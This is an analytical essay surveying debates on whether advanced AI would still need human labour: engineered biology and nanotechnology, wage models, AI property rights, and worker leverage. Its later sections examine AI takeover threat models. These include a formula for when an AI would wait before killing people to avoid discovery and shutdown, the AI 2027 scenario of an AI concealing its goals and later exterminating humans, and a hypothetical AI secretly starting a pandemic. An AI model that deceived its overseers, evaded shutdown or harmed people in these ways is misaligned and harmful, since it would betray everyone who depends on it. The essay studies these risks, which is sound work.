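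Software can also run some of the experiments. In an automated laboratory, a program chooses a test, robots mix the samples, and the program uses the results to choose the next test. Adam, a system built in Britain, identified the functions of several yeast genes this way in 2009. Such laboratories reduce manual work, but people still build them, stock them and clear jams. An AI would have to automate that work too before it could do biology by itself.

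Industry already makes products with microbes grown in tanks. Engineered *E. coli* makes human insulin, and yeast makes tens of billions of litres of fuel alcohol a year. Several attempts to extend this to cheap bulk materials have failed. ExxonMobil began funding research on algae fuel in 2009 and gave up in 2023 without a commercial product. Amyris, a Californian company, engineered yeast to make an oil that could replace diesel, but it dropped its production targets in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

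Larger tanks make it harder to remove heat and get oxygen to every cell. A tank ten times as wide and tall holds a thousand times as much but has only a hundred times the wall area, so each litre has a tenth of the surface through which to lose heat. Open ponds avoid the cost of tanks but let in wild microbes, which often outgrow the engineered ones. Many of these projects failed because they couldn't compete with cheap oil, so an AI that cared more about independence than cost might carry on anyway. But it would still need steel tanks, pumps and electricity, all of which come from the industry it was trying to replace.

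### Wet cells and dry machines

Engineered cells are different from the nanotechnology Drexler proposed, though discussions of AI often treat them as the same thing. A cell's parts float in water, bump into each other at random and stick when they fit. Drexler's machines would be dry, with stiff parts that move along fixed paths like the parts of a car engine. They would build things by mechanosynthesis, using mechanical force to place individual atoms or small molecules in exact positions.

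Dry machines are attractive because they can be strong. Separating two carbon atoms in diamond takes about half an attojoule (a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Yudkowsky and Soares note that the forces holding a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker, and possibly hundreds of times weaker. At room temperature, the random jostling of atoms has an energy of about 0.004 attojoules, so the weakest of these forces are always close to giving way.

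Theoretical calculations suggest that stiff machines could far outperform living ones. Drexler designed a gear of about 3,500 atoms, whereas a ribosome has more than 100,000. In 1998, Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell, a tiny pressure tank of diamond or corundum, and calculated that it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Yudkowsky and Soares expect small factories that double every hour, based on Drexler's 1992 book, *Nanosystems*. They stress that an exact design like Freitas's would probably fail somewhere, but that engineers need only one design that works.

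Laboratories have had little success with diamond. In the early 2000s, Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a collaboration that planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Their first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip an atom at that scale, so it has to bond to the atom, and that bond has to break when the tool pulls away, leaving the atom on the surface. In one set of simulations, the best tool pulled the atoms away four times out of five. A later paper claimed that the same tool would work every time.

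Nobody found out, because the project's only experimental team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, couldn't get clear images of the atoms on a diamond surface. After ten months of trying, it had a few blurred pictures. The group switched to silicon, where it flipped atoms back and forth by pushing on them. The collaboration seems to have petered out in the early 2010s, before anyone had placed carbon on diamond.

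Even tools that worked would face problems because of their small size. As parts shrink, the attraction between their surfaces grows relative to their weight, so dry parts tend to clump. Cells avoid this by being full of water. Defenders of Drexler reply that parts can't clump if strong bonds hold them in place, but this doesn't help parts that have to slide. Critics also argue that enzymes work because they flex, and that a rigid tool would be bad at the chemistry needed to supply its own energy and ingredients. Defenders answer that a tool that puts atoms in place doesn't need to work like an enzyme. Both replies depend on untested designs.

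Anything that copies itself at this scale has a more general drawback. A cell carries its entire factory, including equipment it isn't using, while an excavator runs on fuel refined elsewhere. Specialised machines can therefore use more of their weight for the job itself. Small replicators look most useful at the start, before any refineries exist.

Past forecasts should also lower confidence in molecular nanotechnology. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010. Still, a small group's failure is weak evidence about what a million superintelligences could do. One reader of a history of the diamond project gave them about a 50% chance of building some kind of powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond, and called this a wild guess. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* was glad that Yudkowsky's latest book no longer relies on exotic nanotechnology.

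### Growing workers instead of chips

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes a fallback in case dry machines are impossible. Humans are made of cells, yet they build power stations and chip factories out of steel and silicon. A designer could therefore create a social species, somewhat like ants, born able to do the same. According to the post, a gram of DNA can hold about 215 petabytes of data, which is ample room for the blueprints.

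The hybrid plan is a clever answer to the objection that biology doesn't yield chips, because cells would only have to grow something with hands, not make GPUs themselves. The same commenter, who thinks synthetic biology has a better chance than Drexler's designs, sees no obvious way for it to make GPUs, though he wouldn't bet his future on there being none.

But the plan gives up most of biology's speed, because the creatures would still have to build the same mines, mirrors and lithography machines as anyone else, and concrete would set no faster for them. The storage capacity doesn't help much either, because storing the instructions for a chip factory was never the difficulty, and many of them aren't written down anywhere. Engineered workers would also compete with general-purpose robots, so they would have to be cheaper to grow than robots are to build.

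Another commenter on the post questions the jump from having no artificial replicator to having one that outgrows civilisation, and expects a long middle stage of incomplete closure. He guesses, for example, that a machine shop would take about five years to copy everything in it that it can make, which excludes electronics and certain hard tools. Engineered organisms could well go through a similar stage, in which cells grow by themselves as long as somebody supplies what they can't produce.

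### How long would it take to develop?

As with chipmaking, an AI that thinks quickly still has to wait for its experiments, because cells take time to grow. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, accepts this and compares the problem to a shopping trip. If the trip takes two hours of travel by horse and one hour in the shop, a car that is ten times faster cuts it from three hours to 1.2. Similarly, if biologists spend 80% of a project waiting for results, an AI that thought infinitely fast would still need 80% of the original time.

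The website replies that a good thinker can change the experiments by finding the answer in old data, running many rough tests at once, or preparing for several possible results and skipping the test. An AI might also replace a slow laboratory with a quicker tool, such as a bacterium that it could give new instructions by radio without waiting for a technician. The website cites the Human Genome Project as an example of people removing such delays, since it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget.

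This argument is partly convincing, because bacteria are cheap to test in bulk and a smarter experimenter would waste fewer tests. But the Human Genome Project is a poor guide to design work. Its teams knew from the start what they had to produce, and they could divide the genome among many laboratories and read all the parts at once. Designing an organism involves steps that must happen in order, because each version has to correct the failures of the last. Better reasoning reduces the number of rounds of testing, but nobody knows by how much.

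*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, argues that forecasters have worked out how good AIs might be without asking how hard each technology is to develop. It quotes Cotra's expectation that a population of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology or something equally extreme within a year or two. Epoch does find it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research.

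Epoch mentions fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply that fast, but Epoch calls it weak evidence about AI, since anyone who dislikes the answer can pick a different animal or machine to compare. We also can't infer from flies how long it would take to develop technology that multiplies as quickly. People could always see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but engineers didn't build a working aeroplane until 1903.

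As a remedy, Epoch proposes to study one technology at a time. The analyst defines the technology precisely, states what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimates how long they would take to develop it or what resources they would need. Epoch's historical examples are encouraging. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one reached it, and Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years ahead. But Epoch admits that it picked successes, and both men showed only that a technology could work, which is easier than predicting when it will.

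An analyst forecasting engineered biology could pick a specific technology, such as a pond organism that grows circuits able to run a current AI model at a hundredth of a GPU's speed. The forecast could assume a million AIs, each as good as the best human biologists, with access to today's laboratories. If a round of design and testing takes two weeks, 50 rounds in a row take about two years and 500 take about 19. More AIs could test more designs in each round but wouldn't make the cells grow faster. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the number of rounds, and nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of it.

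Epoch could think of only one public study of this kind, in which Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with plenty of robot labour. He found that the system could double in a matter of weeks, which is close to the speed of Forethought's rats and doesn't require inventing a new organism.

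## Comparative advantage and the difference between useful and needed

If machines can eventually do every job better than people, people might still find paid work, because two producers can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. The economist David Ricardo showed this for trade between countries in 1817. His argument rests on comparative advantage, which a producer has in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than other producers would.

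Imagine that in an hour an AI can make 100 parts or do 50 repairs, while a person can make 1 part or do 2 repairs. The AI is 100 times faster at making parts but only 25 times faster at repairs. In the time each takes to do one repair, the AI could make two parts and the person only half a part. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person one part for each repair. In an hour, the person does two repairs and receives two parts, instead of making one. The AI saves 2.4 minutes of repair work, makes four parts in that time, and has two left after giving the person two.

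Any price between half a part and two parts would benefit both of them. Above two parts, the AI would do its own repairs, so the person cannot earn more than four parts an hour.

### When trade doesn't pay for survival

The person also needs food, warmth and somewhere to live, all of which take land and energy. Suppose the AI could make five parts with the land and energy that keep her alive for an hour. Even if she worked for nothing, her two repairs would save the AI only four parts, so it would do better to use that land and energy itself and repair its own machines. Comparative advantage determines which job she should do, but it doesn't guarantee that the job will earn her enough to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point about whole economies, where the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will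 pay or who will get the gains.

What happens to her then depends on who owns the land. If she owns it and the law protects her, she can live there and earn four parts an hour as well. If she is a tenant, the AI can outbid her. If the AI can simply take the land, trade gives it no reason not to.

Cheap copying of AIs makes her position worse. Suppose AIs are scarce at first, so their owners can charge $100 for an hour of AI work. A part then costs $1, a repair costs $2, and the person earns up to $4 an hour. Now suppose anyone can set up another AI, and the hardware and electricity for an hour of its work cost $5. Competition pushes the price of an AI-hour down towards $5, so a repair costs 10 cents and she earns at most 20 cents an hour. In general, her highest possible wage is

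$$w = p \, \max_j \frac{h_j}{a_j}$$

where $p$ is the price of an hour of AI work, and $h_j$ and $a_j$ are the amounts of job $j$ that she and the AI can do in an hour. Her best job is repairs, where the ratio is 2 to 50, so her wage can't exceed 4% of the price of an AI-hour.

The price of parts has also fallen, to 5 cents each, so she can still buy four with an hour's wages. But she also has to buy food and pay rent, and neither will get cheaper if a growing number of AIs need the same land and energy.

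### Will computing power stay scarce?

The best-known case for lasting human jobs depends on AI work staying expensive. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but points out that computing power will always be limited. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce either $1,000 of medical care or $2,000 of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can produce $200 of care in the same time. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of care, so the human doctor sees the patient even though the AI is five times as productive at medicine.

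When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he explained in a new preface that he had claimed only that people might always have good jobs, not that they would, as many readers had thought. That outcome requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people. A shortage of chips would count, and so would a law restricting how much land and energy data centres can use. A general shortage of energy wouldn't, because people need energy too, and the owners of AI could bid up its price until others couldn't afford food. Smith expects governments to prevent this, and he favours laws that would.

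A rough calculation shows how much depends on the price of chips. Feeding one person on a mostly plant-based diet takes about 1,000 square metres of good cropland. Solar panels on the same land would supply an average of 40 kilowatts, enough for four servers with eight GPUs each. At Binder's estimate of 130 workers per server, those servers could do the thinking of about 520 people. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, the servers could still do the thinking of five. But the four servers would cost $1.7 million, and the field perhaps a few thousand dollars. While chips are this expensive, there will be far too few of them to use up the world's land, and their owners can put the solar panels in a desert. Smith's argument is therefore strong for now but would weaken if automated factories made chips cheap.

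In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers the extreme case of a superintelligence that can build solar collectors all around the Sun. Some people hope it would leave a gap for the Earth, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He compares this to expecting Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, to give a stranger $77, the same fraction of his wealth. Offering to trade for the sunlight is like trying to sell Arnault a cookie for $77. He would have to want the cookie and be unable to get one for less. Similarly, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to make something that a superintelligence valued more than anything it could make with that sunlight itself.

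That seems right if, as Yudkowsky assumes, the superintelligence can take the sunlight without anyone stopping it and cares nothing about people, but those are strong assumptions. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. That is less than a quarter of the electricity the world generates (though growing the food takes far more sunlight), so even a slight concern for people might be enough to save them.

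### A model of wages when AI can do everything

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has worked out what would happen to wages in the long run. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work, if it has enough compute. The total amount of work of a given kind is

$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the amount people do, $Q$ is the compute that goes to this work, and $\alpha$ is the compute needed to do what a person does in an hour. Restrepo also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit.

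AI then takes on all the work that has to expand for the economy to grow, such as producing energy. Some supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay entirely human. Wages settle at

$$w = A \, \max_j \alpha_j$$

where $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute would produce, and the maximum is over the jobs the person can do. Human work is worth exactly the compute it saves. In the repair example, the AI would need 0.04 hours to do what the person does in an hour, and could make four parts in that time, so she earns four parts. People in jobs that AI leaves alone earn less than this formula gives, because AI would take over the work if it paid more.

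In the model, people can also be well paid without being needed. When there is far more AI than human labour, AI makes parts and does most of the repairs, so the price of a repair settles at the AI's own cost of two parts. That is the best price the person can get, but at that price the AI saves nothing by hiring her and would lose nothing if she stopped. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed."

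The share of income that goes to workers shrinks towards zero. It can be no more than

$$\frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where $H$ is the compute needed to replicate all human work and $Q$ is now the economy's total compute. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of at least $10^{16}$ operations a second for a human brain, and $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would then equal about 80,000 times today's compute. If compute doubled every year, it would match human brains in about 16 years, and ten years after that workers would get about 0.1% of income. An AI that needed a hundred times less compute than a brain would bring both dates forward by nearly seven years.

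Wages don't fall to zero, and Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. To see why, suppose some workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way. They would earn their old wages there, so they would stay in the AI economy only if it paid at least as much.

This argument assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, it has to outbid AI for that land, and a person who earns four parts an hour can't pay a rent of five. Restrepo accepts that the argument then fails for wages, but adds that wages and land rents together would still rise. Landowners would therefore be safe, but people who live on wages alone might not be.

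Tools can leave workers in the same way as land. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe an economy where investors can put their money into robots or into equipment for human workers. When robots improve, investors buy more robots and less equipment for people, who then produce less. In this model, wages are proportional to

$$B \, R^{-\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

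where $R$ is the productivity of robots, $B$ is the productivity that technology gives to human workers, and $a$ is equipment's share of income in the human sector. If $a$ is 0.4, doubling the productivity of robots cuts wages by 37% unless $B$ also rises.

Workers do better in another of Trammell and Korinek's models, which leaves out scarce land. If robots are good at different things from people, their arrival is like immigration by people with unusual skills. Some workers lose out, but wages as a whole rise.

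Smith's most optimistic claim is that AI's best uses will keep getting more valuable as society gets richer, so people will always be worth hiring for the rest. Restrepo's basic model doesn't support this, because each additional unit of compute becomes less valuable as compute grows, until its value levels off along with wages. In an extension where AI also does science, workers' share of income still goes to zero, but the equations imply that wages keep rising because better technology makes every hour of human and machine work produce more.

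### Trade backed by law

If wages can fall below the cost of living, people's survival depends on keeping what they own. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thinks that law could protect people and AIs from each other. He imagines an AI that wants only to make paperclips and is about as capable as a human. If it stole metal, people might catch it and switch it off. If the law let it earn money and own property, it could buy the metal safely and make more paperclips. He argues that most AIs with strange goals would have similar reasons to obey the law.

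Such arguments differ in how much they rely on human labour. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that letting AIs own property and make contracts would lead to many small trades that both sides would want to continue. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says this proposal assumes that AIs will still want to employ people, for example to maintain data centres. His own argument, in *The case for AI property rights*, relies instead on owners' fear of one another. The other 49 American states could in theory seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, but then every owner would worry about being next. AIs that owned property might leave people's property alone for the same reason, even if people had no useful skills.

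Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Barnett's post that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for ways to cheat. Barnett replied that people with very different goals mostly live together peacefully, and that few goals would require an AI to break good laws. Byrnes then imagined an AI in a joint venture with people who manage their part of it badly. If they died in a pandemic, the AI could expect to double its wealth, so it might secretly start one even with a 40% chance of getting caught. He added that AIs could agree among themselves to wipe people out and take their property.

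Barnett's argument is convincing for AIs of roughly human ability that live among many others and have to fear the police, but it applies much less to a superintelligence. Assadi's argument also depends on there being many separate owners. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* that AIs might combine into one successor that pursues a mixture of their goals, and that successor would have nobody left to fear.

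### Ants and horses

People who doubt that AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that ants would be well worth hiring. She estimates that $5 of sugar a day would pay for a colony of a million ants, which could keep a small cafeteria floor clean, and says ants would be even more useful inside pipes. People don't hire them because they can't tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, whereas an AI could easily do both with people.

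Grace is right about ants, but they can get into places that people can't, and people may lose that kind of advantage over AI. Grace accepts that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point. People might then get paid only for moving out of the way, as when someone lures ants out of a kitchen with honey. An AI would pay for that only if it cost less than removing people by force. Ants would also lose their cafeteria job if a cleaning robot cost less than $5 a day.

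Horses are a better comparison because people employed them and then stopped. Pulling things was still what horses did best after cars arrived, but people replaced most of them anyway. Smith explains that horses used resources that had become more valuable for other purposes, mainly city land and the time people spent caring for them. Yudkowsky adds that it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to keep it alive. Both explanations match the example of the person whose land is worth five parts when her work is worth four.

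The comparison between workers and horses fails on ownership. Horses owned no fields and kept none of their earnings, whereas people own the land, the companies and the AI systems, and can vote to tax AI. If machines did all the work, a person with shares in an AI company might lose her wages and still become much richer. The fate of horses is therefore a realistic warning for someone who has only her labour to sell and no help from the state, and it would apply to everyone if AI took control of the land.

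People's affection for horses has kept up some demand for them. Trammell and Korinek note that real spending on horses has risen and fallen since cars arrived but hasn't approached zero. Still, that demand supports far fewer horses than once pulled carts and ploughs.

### Do people improve an AI's work?

A person might also be worth employing to check an AI's work, even if the AI is better at the job. She helps only if she corrects more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose the AI is right a fraction $r$ of the time, and she corrects a fraction $c$ of its mistakes but spoils a fraction $d$ of its right answers. The two do better together than the AI alone if

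$$(1-r)\,c > r\,d$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a human checker catches half its mistakes, she can wrongly change up to 5.6% of its right answers and still improve overall accuracy. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. As AI improves, a checker has to become very good at knowing when to leave its answers alone.

In chess, human help was useful to computers only for a time. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but for some years afterwards people with computers could still beat computers alone. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any kind of help, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were good at deciding which program to trust in which position. Chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse. Yudkowsky and Soares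 write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that teams of people and computers now play worse than an AI alone, though they don't cite any results.

Medical experiments have found something similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases, and let a random half use the AI model GPT-4 as well as their usual sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. The trial was small, and a written case leaves out much of what doctors do, such as noticing a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned. But GPT-4 was also much weaker than the models of 2026.

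*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

A less accurate inspector can still be valuable if she makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI inspector misses 1% of faults, and a second copy of it misses the same ones. A person who misses 5% at random would reduce the share that both inspectors miss from 1% to 0.05%, so she is a better second inspector than the copy. This is the best version of the argument that AI will need diverse human viewpoints. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence could design AI minds that use less energy than people and differ from each other far more than people do. A second AI that missed only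 1% of faults, independently of the first, would cut the share to 0.01%. But many of today's AI models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes may overlap, and human inspectors could stay useful until developers fix that.

Anyone who loses money from mistakes, such as a hospital or an electricity company, would buy this work. A hospital may also have to employ human doctors because the law requires it or patients insist. An AI running its own power stations would pay people only for the faults they caught, and would stop when another AI could catch them more cheaply.

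### Work that people want from people

Chess players still earn money from chess, even though a phone can beat all of them, because fans want to watch people play. Trammell and Korinek cite Korinek's guess that human workers may also stay in demand for childcare, the arts and religious services, and for judging whether AI systems act on human values. All of these jobs could survive however good AI gets, because the customer wants a human as well as the service.

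It is hard to know how much people would pay for this. Restrepo doubts that they would insist on a human therapist if an AI could give them the attention of a team of the world's best therapists at any hour. Some patients surely would, but many might choose the AI once they had tried both. Smith expects people to be generous if AI makes them rich, and thinks a haircut might cost $300 in a country with an average income of $10 million.

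The buyers in these cases are other people, who need a source of income. A town of 1,000 people might make a living by teaching, entertaining and cutting hair for each other. If each of them also spends $10,000 a year on food, electricity and machines from companies that employ only AI, the town has to bring in $10 million a year from outside. It can do this easily if its people own shares in those companies, or if the government taxes AI and shares out the money. If they own nothing and get no help, their money runs out, even if they still want each other's services.

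People could also try to sell concerts to AIs, but an AI that wanted only more chips or paperclips would have no use for a concert. An AI that valued human music for its own sake would already care about something people do.

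## Whether being needed protects people, and for how long

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them alive because it needs their work. AI Impacts makes this argument in reply to Yudkowsky, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The group answers that both sides can lose a conflict, because if everyone died today, the power stations would soon stop and the AI could no longer run.

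### Why killing everyone could be suicide

The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and must keep running to achieve them. It also assumes that the AI would need to practise operating power stations and making chips before it could do without people, and that people would notice it practising.

AI Impacts adds that people might give an AI the practice themselves, for example by asking it to design self-copying spacecraft to test whether it could reproduce. The group calls that request obviously dangerous, but companies that automate mines and factories are making a similar request one job at a time.

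The AI could also try to enslave or persuade the workers it needed and kill everyone else. AI Impacts doubts that this would work, because the AI would need the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills, and they live all over the world. This argument is convincing as long as the AI needs tens of millions of workers. Few of them would turn up for work while the AI was killing their families, and they would also need farmers and doctors. The argument is much less convincing if the AI needs only a few thousand people, whom it could pay or threaten individually.

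Being needed protects people only from an AI that plans well enough to realise it needs them. An AI without long-term goals might not care whether it doomed itself. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources or kill anyone, but it could still do so by mistake. On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI stands for "transformative AI"), one reader compared this danger to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The reader imagined an AI that is only acting the part of a villain but seizes enough computers and electricity to bring down society, and later needs maintenance that nobody is left to do.

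Other LessWrong readers thought the group had underestimated a capable AI. One wrote that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence, since it would hardly miss such an obvious problem. Another doubted that the need for human know-how would delay an AI with hands and senses as good as ours, but expected that it could become self-sufficient fastest and with the fewest resources by keeping some people around, possibly for several generations.

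The reader who complained that AI Impacts hadn't looked at the problem from the AI's side agreed that an AI would need people for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long. An AI trying to end that need could leave most of its chips switched off as spares, send a few robots out to scavenge, or wait for companies to build robots and solar-powered data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. None of this would make AI independent today, but it would shorten the time AI needs people.

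Yudkowsky agrees with AI Impacts that an AI would need people at first. When somebody suggested that he use pandemics instead of nanotechnology to explain how an AI could kill everyone, he replied that this would leave out a step, because an AI would need its own manufacturing before it made sense to kill the people who keep its computers running. He and AI Impacts disagree mainly about how soon an AI could have that manufacturing, which he thinks it could get by repurposing algae.

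### Why an AI might take control first

Needing people gives an AI a reason to delay killing them, but no reason to leave them in charge. Suppose an AI would have a chance $S_0$ of surviving if it killed everyone now, and a chance $S_1$ if it did so in a year. While it waits, there is a chance $h$ that people discover its plans and shut it down. If it cares only about surviving, it does better to wait when

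$$(1-h)\,S_1 > S_0$$

Suppose the yearly risk of discovery is 20%. An AI with a 1% chance of surviving alone should wait if that chance will rise to 2% in a year. An AI with a 90% chance should act now, because waiting a year would give it at most an 80% chance. Fear of discovery could therefore lead an AI to attack before it was fully self-sufficient. If it had already taken control and the yearly risk had fallen to 1%, it could wait until its chance of surviving was close to 99%.

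An AI that still depends on people has a motive to seize power early, because being in control would make it safer to wait until it no longer needs them. This fits Cotra's view in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could rule while people still did key physical work. She adds that the systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or forcing people into building whatever was missing. An AI that tried to take over soon would have to take steps toward self-sufficiency, and people could watch for those steps.

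AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes an AI that waits before turning against people. In the darker of its two endings, an American company builds an AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended. By late 2027 the AI could perhaps launch a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it makes itself useful and earns their trust. During 2028 it directs workers through phones and smart glasses as they build factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 people realise that the economy no longer needs them, though they live in luxury on a universal basic income. The AI still waits, because more power makes success more certain. In 2030 it wants the land where people live for its factories, and it kills them.

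In this scenario, people lose their last realistic chance of control at the end of 2027, but the AI lets them live for about two and a half more years, until the middle of 2030. They never use their labour as leverage, because the AI seems trustworthy and the pay is excellent. Once the AI no longer needs them, it kills them because they are in the way. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aren't attached to this particular version, and a scenario can't show that a real AI would have such goals, but this one illustrates how people could become unnecessary without an obvious moment to object.

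### What workers could withhold

People who knew that an AI depended on them could bargain with it by threatening to stop work. Electricity workers could shut down most AI systems within a week, but hospitals and water pumps would lose power too. Chip workers could strike with much less immediate harm to the public, but the AI could run for years on the chips it already had. Data-centre technicians are better placed, because they could stop an AI without cutting off electricity elsewhere. They could also switch off the machines even if the AI didn't need their work, but they would probably lose that ability if robots took over the building.

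Strikes need coordination as well. A technician who walks out alone loses her wages and achieves nothing if somebody else can take over. If an AI needs $N$ workers and $P$ people could do the work, a strike succeeds only if the share who refuse is greater than

$$1-\frac{N}{P}$$

If the AI needs 30 million workers and 40 million people could do the jobs, it will be short of workers only if more than a quarter of them refuse. If it needs only 3,000 people to follow instructions through an earpiece, and a billion adults could do that, more than 99.9997% would have to refuse. But if the 3,000 must be chip specialists and only 4,000 exist, the share falls back to just over a quarter, or about 1,000 people. Workers' power therefore depends on how hard they are to replace as well as on how many the AI needs.

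Three thousand specialists could organise a strike more easily than 30 million strangers, but an AI could also buy their loyalty more easily. Paying each specialist $1 million a year would cost $3 billion, while paying 30 million people that much would cost $30 trillion, or about a quarter of the world's annual output.

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long workers would have this leverage. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, and that it could do so a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it, and if he is right about the timing, they would have at least ten years to refuse. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AIs better than the best human experts might need only a year or two to get human workers to build the robots they lacked. That would leave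 people little time to organise, especially if the AI gave them no reason to suspect it.

### When people own the machines

Workers would also lose bargaining power if every AI did exactly what its owners wanted, because the owners could replace strikers with machines. In the happier ending of AI 2027, a committee of company leaders and officials controls a loyal superintelligence and mostly uses it well. But Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that rulers with such an AI could ignore the law, the public and even their former allies.

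*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. Governments have needed educated workers and motivated soldiers, which gave them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule, which helped them become democracies about two generations later. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who may refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow him. Obedient AI could take over much of the surveillance and fighting, which would leave him less dependent on people who might refuse.

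A government that relies on its citizens' taxes also has a reason to look after them, because it loses money when they are too ill or badly educated to work. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it could neglect them and lose little money. Binder compares a fully automated country to a petrostate, whose rulers can pay for everything with oil money and often ignore their people.

Rivalry between countries would make it hard for a government to protect its citizens' leverage by slowing automation. Binder points out that a small country with automated industry could have more firepower than a much more populous one without it. If economies double every year, a country two years ahead of its rival produces four times as much.

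Oil states are useful but imperfect evidence of how automation would affect politics. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent a lot of oil money on public services and government jobs. But their citizens have little say in government, so people might lose political power without becoming poor. Norway stayed a democracy after finding oil, but it was already one, and it still needs its people's work and taxes. There is no modern example of a government that needs neither.

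*Position* urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their people. This timing makes sense because voters have more influence while the state still needs them. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the state to share out the wealth would give it power over people, who would depend on it for their income when it no longer depended on them. Letting people own shares in AI companies directly would reduce this problem, though only if the government respected their property.

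Workers might not notice that they are losing power. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while some tasks still require people, then collapse before machines can do everything. Technicians could therefore be earning more than ever shortly before their strikes stopped mattering.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse, such as rich companies lobbying for more automation, but leave out feedback that could slow the slide, such as protest movements. Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect. In a bank run, customers who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expected to lose their leverage might likewise use it early, by striking or demanding new laws.

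This is a good objection, because workers have the most power before anyone can replace them, but it doesn't show that they would win. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it, and they answer that the pressures spread from one part of society to another. If people used the state to protect their jobs, for example, companies that profited from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Binder is more hopeful about what automation could provide. He thinks that within about a decade of full automation, everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American, and that the main obstacles would be political.

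### When the need might end

Cotra wrote in January 2026 that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it will never happen. Cotra's forecast averages more than 5 percentage points a year over the next decade, compared with less than 0.5 a year over the next two decades for Lee's.

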